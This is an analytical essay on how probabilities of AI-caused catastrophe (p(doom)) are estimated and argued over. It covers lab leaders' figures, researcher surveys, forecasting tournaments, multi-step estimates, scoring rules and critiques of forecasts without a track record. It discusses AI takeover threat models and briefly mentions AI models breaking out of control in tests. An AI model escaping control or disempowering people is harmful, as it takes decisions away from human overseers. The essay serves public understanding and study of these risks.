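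In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a 7% risk of AI takeover under the most ambitious plan and 75% where there is almost no dedicated effort. This 68-point gap between one person's estimates is nearly as wide as the range of the best-known p(doom) figures. Greenblatt still recommends working mainly on two of the less ambitious plans, which rely heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. The plan with the lowest risk isn't necessarily the best use of effort if it is unlikely to happen.

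Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, has estimated the risk of catastrophe under the plan his group recommends but not under the alternatives. The group's *AI 2040* sets out a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group puts the chance of something like this plan happening at 5% to 20%, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he considers it the least bad plan he knows of. He must therefore think the alternatives carry a risk above 15%, but how much the plan would reduce the risk depends on whether he puts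 theirs at 20% or 80%.

### Amodei's dice

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejected a view he remembered from when he was new to the field, when people sometimes imagined building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon, for instance, depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Amodei wrote that the risks can never be exactly zero, but that the right choices can make them "very small".

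This is compatible with the 25% he gave in September 2025 if that figure was an average over good and bad choices. Together, the statements limit how confident he can be that people will choose well. Suppose "very small" means 2%, and both statements refer to the same outcome and still represent his view. Even if bad choices made catastrophe certain, the chance of bad choices would have to be at least 23% for the average to reach 25%. If bad choices led to catastrophe only half the time, that chance would have to be about 48%. So "very small" is much less reassuring than it sounds, unless Amodei has become more optimistic since he gave the 25%.

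He also distinguishes between pacing AI development and pausing it, and the 25% gives no basis for that distinction. In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for pacing, which means slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He was claiming that pacing has a negative policy effect, meaning that it lowers the risk. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The point about authoritarian states concerns how a pause would affect the risk. Losing or delaying the benefits is a drawback of pausing that the policy effect doesn't include, and infeasibility concerns whether a pause could be achieved. Someone who accepts his 25% could reject all of these arguments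 and demand a pause.

### Warnings that change what happens

Pichai thinks the risk partly corrects itself, which he called its "self-modulating aspect". In his conversation with Fridman, he admitted that organising all of humanity around a goal is very hard, but argued that if p(doom) really is high, everyone will at some point unite to prevent the catastrophe. This explains how he could call the underlying risk "pretty high" while also saying he was optimistic. He apparently meant that catastrophe would be fairly likely if people did little, and that he expects them to do a lot.

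Recent experience is only partly encouraging. Ord had once expected humanity to unite against a clear, immediate danger, but concluded from the Covid pandemic that such unity lasts a few months before people divide along the usual political and national lines. Afterwards, Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for future pandemics. But scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years. Pichai's argument also requires people to recognise the danger while they can still act, and it fails if enough of them relax because they expect everyone else to respond.

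A forecast that makes itself less likely to come true is self-defeating. Suppose an engineer warns a council that a bridge will probably collapse this winter, and the council repairs it in time. The warning was useful, but anyone who checks only whether the bridge fell will conclude that the engineer was wrong.

Publishing a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe would be 30% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that remove half a point of risk. Publishing a forecast of 30% would then lower the risk to 15%, half the forecast. Only a forecast of 20% would remain correct after publication, because the precautions it prompted would remove 10 points from the original 30%.

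Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published, because people's response to it changes the risk. Suppose the risk is 30% and people ignore any forecast up to 20%, but respond to a higher one by cutting the risk to 10%. Any forecast up to 20% is then too low, and any higher forecast is too high. One person's p(doom) will rarely have this much influence, but Hubinger's post and Coxon's resignation reached a very large audience, and within a day a senator was promising a bill.

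If no catastrophe has happened by September 2036, people will disagree about whether Hubinger was right. Precautions may have worked, or the danger may never have been as great as he thought. Even if he was right about the risk and nobody acted on it, a risk just above 10% would leave almost a 90% chance of no catastrophe. To tell these possibilities apart, a forecaster would have to state in advance what would happen without the precautions, then look for evidence along the way, much as climate scientists study emissions separately from the warming they cause.

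The AI Futures Project made its forecast explicitly conditional. According to Semafor, the group predicted in its 2025 scenario that humanity would not survive if AI progress continued unchecked. If governments adopted the group's plan and everyone survived, that would not refute the prediction, because AI progress would not have continued unchecked. This condition also makes the prediction hard to test, and a careless forecaster could use one like it to excuse almost any failure.

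Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". People who are sure that nothing will help have no reason to take precautions, and without precautions the danger grows. This is much less true of a forecast like 25%, which leaves plenty of room for precautions to help. A more serious danger for the labs is the belief Coxon attributed to people at Anthropic, that no one else will act responsibly and so they must reach superintelligence first. If several labs believe this about one another, each has a reason to hurry, and the resulting race confirms their fears.

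### Which choices, by whom, and by how much

One objection to Amodei's point about the dice is that anyone could make it at any level of risk. Whether catastrophe is 1% or 90% likely, the risk probably depends on what people do. A passenger who asks how dangerous a flight is learns very little from hearing only that good pilots make flying safe. Amodei's point can even distract from a high number by shifting attention from the present danger to what might be possible under better conditions.

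Fatalists need to hear the point, and the objection doesn't make it false. But to be useful, it must specify the choices, who would make them and how much difference they would make. Amodei does some of this. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing at the frontier. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators. Each of these measures is specific enough for a reader to examine and dispute, unlike "the right choices".

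People disagree more about who should make the choices. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was currently winning the race Amodei proposed to slow. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments and other bodies that set rules for them. The effect of an action can depend on who takes it. A company that slows down voluntarily may lose its lead to a rival, whereas a law could slow both.

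The effect of a measure that needs several countries to cooperate depends heavily on whether they will. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says the hard questions are whether various restraints are feasible and desirable in practice, especially internationally. It is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation, but warns against ruling out an extraordinary effort, because political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world. If a treaty would cut the risk by 30 percentage points but a campaign for it raises the chance of a treaty by only one point, the campaign cuts the risk by 0.3 points. That could still be worth a great deal when the outcome is human extinction, but a government would want to compare it with a less ambitious law it could pass this year.

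## How the way of asking shapes the number

Even when a question specifies the outcome, the period and the assumptions, people's answers depend on its wording, the response scale and the setting. These are all part of elicitation, the process of getting a probability from a person. Researchers have estimated some of the errors that elicitation introduces, and a few are much larger than the gap between Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10%.

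Amodei gave his 25% on a conference stage, when a journalist asked him for a number. In a structured elicitation, the organisers set a date and define the event precisely enough that strangers could later agree on whether it happened. Participants have days or weeks to write down their reasons, read other people's and revise their answers. Their forecasts may still be wrong, but they have a chance to notice mistakes, such as giving extinction a higher probability by 2050 than by 2100.

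### A survey of AI researchers

The best-known figures from outside the labs come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In autumn 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and about 15% of them, 2,778 people, replied. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

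| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question describes a narrower event than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome. The narrower event can't be more likely, yet its median answer was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but random assignment should have produced groups with similar opinions. The 2022 round had the same gap. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Answers also cluster at round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from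 5% to 10%.

The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is almost 6%. Some high answers reflect what people really believe, but error also raises the mean, because someone whose considered view is 1% can err by at most one point downwards but by up to 99 points upwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect, and cites evidence that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. A journalist can therefore truthfully report that researchers put the risk over the next century at 5%, using the median, or at 14%, using the mean.

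Wording mattered even more for dates. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap of almost 70 years. They warned that their respondents were experts in AI, not forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as reliable.

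Critics have also questioned who answers such surveys and what the wording suggests to them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the extinction questions were framed. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, defends it in its *FAQ*, saying that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. It also reports that people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

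This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers inflated the result. But it gives less reason to treat the 5% as a considered judgment, because many respondents had hardly thought about the subject before they were surveyed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

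The figures are also three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still describing the results as "coming soon". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first question in the table for the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. But the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, picked from bands instead of writing a number, and answered a question that now included the word "unimpeded". AI had also advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered. Because of these differences, the result can't show how much opinion has changed.

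### Four months of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a much more careful exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions one or two years ahead. From June to October, they made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations. Hadshar and the institute reported these median forecasts about AI:

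| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups had the same definitions and the same deadline, so the eightfold gap on extinction can't come from the ambiguities that make lab leaders' figures hard to compare. Discussion didn't close the gap either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither group had moved the other much, despite the incentives. Some participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the original reasoning in the meantime.

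Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive don't explain most of the gap either. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high. Part of the remaining difference may come from who signed up. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long treated AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

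The tournament's researchers also found, in a separate survey of college graduates, that the way they asked the question greatly changed the answers. They asked one group for the probability that AI would cause extinction, and the median answer was 5%. They showed another group examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". That group's median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

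Neither answer is obviously the public's real opinion. People who answer 5% on a scale from 0 to 100 may just mean "small", and people who answer 1 in 15 million may just mean "a good deal less likely than lightning". The researchers changed the examples and the format together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. AI Impacts argues that a researcher in its own survey who meant one in a million would presumably have typed 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would have typed 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably seen other examples of rare events, also gave similar or slightly higher answers. These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect, but even an effect a thousand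 times smaller would cut an estimate by a factor of 750. Interviewers always ask lab leaders for a percentage, but they could easily ask some of them for "1 in X" instead.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The tournament's experts had said 12% for the same event in 2022, but they were a different group and weren't asked to assume a scenario, so the figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

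Superforecasters on the new panel gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. So the disagreement in the tournament was probably about whether harm could reach the scale of extinction, rather than whether AI is dangerous at all.

Even careful organisers can misreport what they asked. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had actually asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Someone who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, could answer 23% while thinking rapid progress very unlikely. A reader pointed out the mistake, and the institute revised its report.

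### Multiplying the steps

Another way to reach a number is to split the question into steps, estimate the probability of each one and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated each step assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
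|---|---|---|
| People can build, at acceptable cost, AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into permanent human disempowerment, and that is an existential catastrophe | About 38% | 5% |

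The last row combines two steps. Every estimate is at least 38%, but their product is 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10%.

Readers can see exactly where they disagree with a calculation like this, but not with a bare 25%. But such chains tend to produce low totals, because each added step multiplies the total by a number below one, and people seldom assign 99% to a claim about the future. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so the risk from other routes, such as a terrorist's use of AI, has to be added separately.

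People also find it hard to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance when considered alone. Multiplying them gives 25%. But if both are likely only when alignment is hard, the first happening is evidence that alignment is hard, and the chance of the second might rise to 80%. The chance of both would then be 40%.

Bates measured a gap of this kind in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest essay that used Carlsmith's structure. Bates asked 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk, to estimate the probability of each step and the overall probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI if human-level AI is invented. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were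 29.6% and 39.1%. Bates regards the two methods as roughly consistent, though the step-by-step figure was lower in both cases.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and list the ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Doom requires all four to fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each one works, given that the earlier ones have failed, then:

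P(doom) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

If each of the four survival stories has a 50% chance of working even after the others have failed, the probability of doom is about 6%. At 30% each it is 24%, and at 10% each it is 66%. Getting it down to 1% would require a 68% chance for each story. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that optimists would have to be unreasonably confident in their survival stories to rule out a significant risk. They define doom to include near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, and they consider a period of a few thousand years, so their P(doom) should be higher than Carlsmith's even if they agreed with him about AI.

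The two methods are mathematically the same. "All four protections fail" is also a chain of four steps, and a consistent person who gives a protection a 40% chance of working also gives it a 60% chance of failing. But people facing an unfamiliar question tend to give a middling, slightly sceptical answer whichever way it is put. Someone who answers 40% when asked how likely each of the four protections is to fail gets a P(doom) of 2.6%. If the questions are instead about whether each protection will work, the same answers imply a 60% chance of each failing and a P(doom) of 13%. The fivefold difference comes entirely from the wording of the questions. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, and count this as an advantage. Anyone using either method can check for the problem by asking how likely each protection is to work and how likely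 it is to fail, then seeing whether the two answers add up to 100%.

### Averaging over uncertain inputs

Bates's main argument is about uncertainty in the inputs. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5%, but the eight possible combinations give results ranging from 0.1% to 72.9%.

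| High-risk steps | Share of combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 1% in half of the combinations, because two safe steps bring it that low even if the third is dangerous. The average is 12.5% mainly because of the one combination in which all three steps are dangerous. Bates applied this reasoning to the survey answers, gave a headline figure of 1.6%, and argued that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, although the survey averages were around 20%.

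The lower figure describes a typical possibility. A person who has to decide whether to accept the gamble without knowing which combination is real should use the average, which is still 12.5% in the example, because it includes the less common but much more dangerous combinations. The calculation assumes that the steps are uncertain for unrelated reasons. If one hidden fact makes all three steps 10% or all three 90%, the average risk is 36.5%, nearly three times as high, and there is no large group of moderately safe cases.

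Bates makes a stronger case for more research into which kind of world this is, for example by estimating how likely alignment is to be easy. Two people who both say 12% may mean different things. One may think the risk is about 12% whatever researchers discover, while the other expects to learn within a few years that it is either tiny or enormous. The second person has much more reason to fund that research before making irreversible decisions.

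### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton has given two very different estimates of the same risk. His independent impression, based on his own reasoning alone, is that the risk is over 50%. His all-things-considered estimate, after he gives weight to the views of others, is 10% to 20%. The two are consistent because Hinton knows that other well-informed researchers think the danger is much smaller, and he allows for the possibility that they are right.

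A simple weighted average shows how large this allowance is. If Hinton's own view were exactly 50%, and he took his peers' view to be 5%, a final estimate of 15% would give his own judgement a weight of about 22% and theirs 78%. He may not have calculated anything like this, but the arithmetic shows how much a person can defer to others without it being visible in the single number they give.

A listener who can ask only Hinton, and wants his best advice, should use the 10% to 20%. Someone combining many experts' opinions should use their independent impressions, since otherwise some opinions count more than once.

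Suppose Ana's independent impression is 50%, and Ben and Chloe each think 10%. The average is 23%. Now suppose Ben and Chloe respect Ana and move halfway towards her before anyone asks them, so they both say 30% while Ana still says 50%. The average rises to 37%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI, because Ana's opinion has entered it three times. If all three had instead settled on their original average of 23% before being asked, a listener might think they had each reached that number separately.

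Published lists of p(doom) values mix people's own readings of the evidence with all-things-considered estimates, which also take other people's views into account. Lab leaders rarely say which they are giving. Amodei's 25% could be his own reading, or that reading adjusted for the views of sceptical colleagues. Structured elicitations can separate the two by recording people's answers before they see anyone else's. After several rounds of feedback, like those Saeri and colleagues used, the final answers are at least partly all-things-considered, so averaging them with surveys the participants had already read risks counting those surveys twice.

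### Rewarding honest forecasts

Weather forecasters have a good reason to say what they think, because their employers can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. To do this fairly, employers need a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true credence. A common example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

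If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the reported probability, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20%, 0.20 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. Without the squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.32 for saying 20% but only 0.20 for saying 0%, so a forecaster who wanted a good score would say 0% despite believing 20%.

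Even a proper scoring rule fails for extinction, because forecasters can receive a score only if humanity survives, and in that case the lowest forecast always scores best. Someone who cares only about the score should therefore say 0%, whatever they believe. Survival also provides very little evidence about who was right. If a listener initially trusts two forecasters equally, and one says 10% while the other says 1%, the listener should favour the second by only about 52 to 48 after the deadline passes safely.

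Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed also asking forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say, because organisers can score those predictions as soon as the answers are in. The 2022 tournament used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for every question with a deadline after 2030. Participants who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the AI experts.

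That fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting one another, and that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. A group whose members all made the same mistake would still score well on this test.

The other substitute is to score the same people on questions that have been settled. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with them. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures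 of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

Over all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so the experts are not necessarily closer to the truth about extinction. Knowing how fast AI will improve on a mathematics test is also only one part of knowing whether it will kill everyone.

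The scoring does give a reason to prefer a group's median to any one person's number. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, and individuals failed to beat a simple prediction that nothing would change. But these results come from short-run questions, and critics such as Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, deny that combining guesses about extinction improves them. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

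## Can a number without a track record mean anything?

Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting human extinction, and even a careful survey cannot create one. Some critics conclude that the leaders' figures should carry no weight. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most thorough case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using such forecasts, but not to forecasting as an academic activity, and they accept that companies may find the forecasts helpful.

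Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: generalise from similar past events, deduce the probability from a reliable theory, or ask the sceptic to trust a subjective judgement. They argue that none of these works for extinction from AI. They also hold that a government must be able to justify costly restrictions to the public. If all of this is right, a government should not restrict AI development on the basis of a forecaster's 10% estimate.

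### Similar cases

Most risk estimates rely on a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one being estimated. An insurer might estimate a driver's risk from accidents among drivers in the same city, and using a different set of accidents might change the estimate by a fifth. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has long studied forecasters, extends the method to events that look unique. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a Greek exit would have resembled earlier forced currency conversions and withdrawals from international agreements.

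Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI would be very different from anything that has happened before. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these helps much in estimating how likely developers are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Attempts to find a reference class somewhat support them. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several and got starting estimates of 5% to 60% for the probability that AI will control humanity's present resources, but warned that the exercise was rough and required many subjective choices. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, puts Hubinger's 10% in a very different class, failed predictions of catastrophe. He cites a British prime minister who declared after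 the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. These failures are weaker evidence against Hubinger's forecast than they seem, because the people Mueller cites were certain of catastrophe, while a forecast of slightly over 10% treats survival as much more likely.

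The usual reply is that people often assign sensible probabilities to unprecedented events. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators still wrote that no invasion was coming. Russia invaded on 24 February. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities for one-off events. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him, but they question the evidence behind estimates of AI catastrophe.

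They give the example of announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would take that number seriously without asking for their evidence. But suppose astronomers had detected a ship on course for Earth. People would know it was coming but not what its passengers wanted. They would have no similar cases to count, yet they would be foolish to treat the danger as zero. AI falls somewhere between the two stories. Several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and their models are improving quickly, but there is far less evidence about whether people could control it.

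### Theory and judgement

A good theory can replace past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a large asteroid impact, which no human has ever witnessed. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls as energy rises and extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain, but this assumption is shakier than any in the asteroid calculation and has no bearing on loss of control.

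Defenders can answer that a partial theory is still useful. Some steps in Carlsmith's chain, for example, have support. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence that companies can build AI systems that plan and act, and that they have strong incentives to use them. The last steps, from damage to permanent disempowerment, remain conjecture. A reader can therefore be fairly confident about part of the calculation, but the final probability is no more certain than its least certain factor.

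That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using forecasters' records on other questions to decide whom to trust. They say that someone who is excellent at predicting elections would not persuade anyone that aliens were about to land, because the two subjects are too different.

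They also argue that a record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Their average Brier scores differ by about 0.01³ ÷ 3, or one three-millionth. Chance affects scores so much more than this that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show who was better.

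This is correct for total scores, but an examiner can find the error faster by looking only at the events to which the cautious forecaster gave 1%. In the example, about 0.5% of those events happen, and a few thousand such forecasts would expose the error. If the true probability were one in a million each time, 300 independent forecasts of 1% would probably be enough, because if 1% were accurate, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events occurred. An examiner can therefore detect when a forecaster exaggerates small risks of earthquakes or bank failures. The examiner still can't show that accuracy about bank failures carries over to extinction, so the argument from track records depends mostly on the missing reference class.

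Researchers have begun to test how far such forecasting skill extends to other kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on conventional questions, and that the next task is to learn how their accuracy declines on others. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate harms from AI, ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. Researchers can check the forecasts for the smaller harms within a few years.

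These systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 below 5%, so their chance of extinction by 2036 must also be below 5%, less than half of Hubinger's minimum. Their record on ordinary questions is a reason to take the disagreement seriously, but it doesn't show who is right, partly because AI forecasters may have absorbed estimates people have already published.

### What a government can justify

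Narayanan and Kapoor's political premise is that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would require a sacrifice from the companies and people who benefit from them. It would owe them an explanation, and citing experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 10% would not be enough if those experts couldn't explain their estimate.

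Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concludes that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment under the essay, a reader asks how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They also imply a number of their own. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and called it optimistic, they remarked that this was about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic, which implies that their optimistic figure would be around 0.015%.

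They answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so those people have to justify their estimates and people who oppose restrictions don't. For the same reason, they discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why forecasters might underestimate it. For example, a high p(doom) may be a sign of commitment among AI safety researchers. This burden of proof is a reasonable rule for deciding who must argue first. It supports the conclusion that nobody has justified a restriction yet, but not that the risk is small or that restrictions would increase it.

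They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The last condition is very strict. A smoke alarm would fail it, because hardly anyone would buy one if houses almost never caught fire, but that is a poor reason to go without one when nobody knows how often houses burn. The commenter suggests also requiring that a policy be helpful if the risk is high. Independent testing of models might meet both conditions. A long pause on development would help only if the risk is high, and a promise to do nothing would help only if it is negligible, so anyone choosing between those two has to form some view of how likely the danger is.

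Governments can often explain a policy without a percentage. They can describe how a catastrophe might happen and what models did in tests or in the break-outs of 2026, then let the public judge. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but they call it "admirably blunt" because it warned of extinction without any pretense of measuring the risk.

### Pinker and Alexander

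In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, had the same dispute with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and long-standing critic of predictions of doom. Pinker's view of such probabilities dates from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* reproduces the passage, in which he wrote that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a stated probability for a very unlikely event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence".

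This fairly describes any credence, so it is a criticism only if the assessor's confidence doesn't follow the evidence. Much of the exchange was about whose confidence did.

Alexander challenged Pinker on 20 September to a public debate with money on the outcome. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He shared Alexander's respect for bets as a way to keep thinkers honest, but argued that people should bet on verifiable predictions, not on which speaker an audience prefers. He also stood by his description of most doom scenarios as "preposterous".

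Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, responds by examining Pinker's predictions. Alexander says that Pinker had doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022, when models failed to add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger versions would not overcome such failures. In 2023, he doubted that progress would be exponential. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander notes that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander concedes that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability.

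The record is a good reason to discount Pinker's expectations about what AI will be able to do. It is a weaker reason to discount his doubts about extinction, because accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with long-run estimates. Alexander also needs more than growing intelligence to reach his own figures, which Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* as between one in five and one in three.

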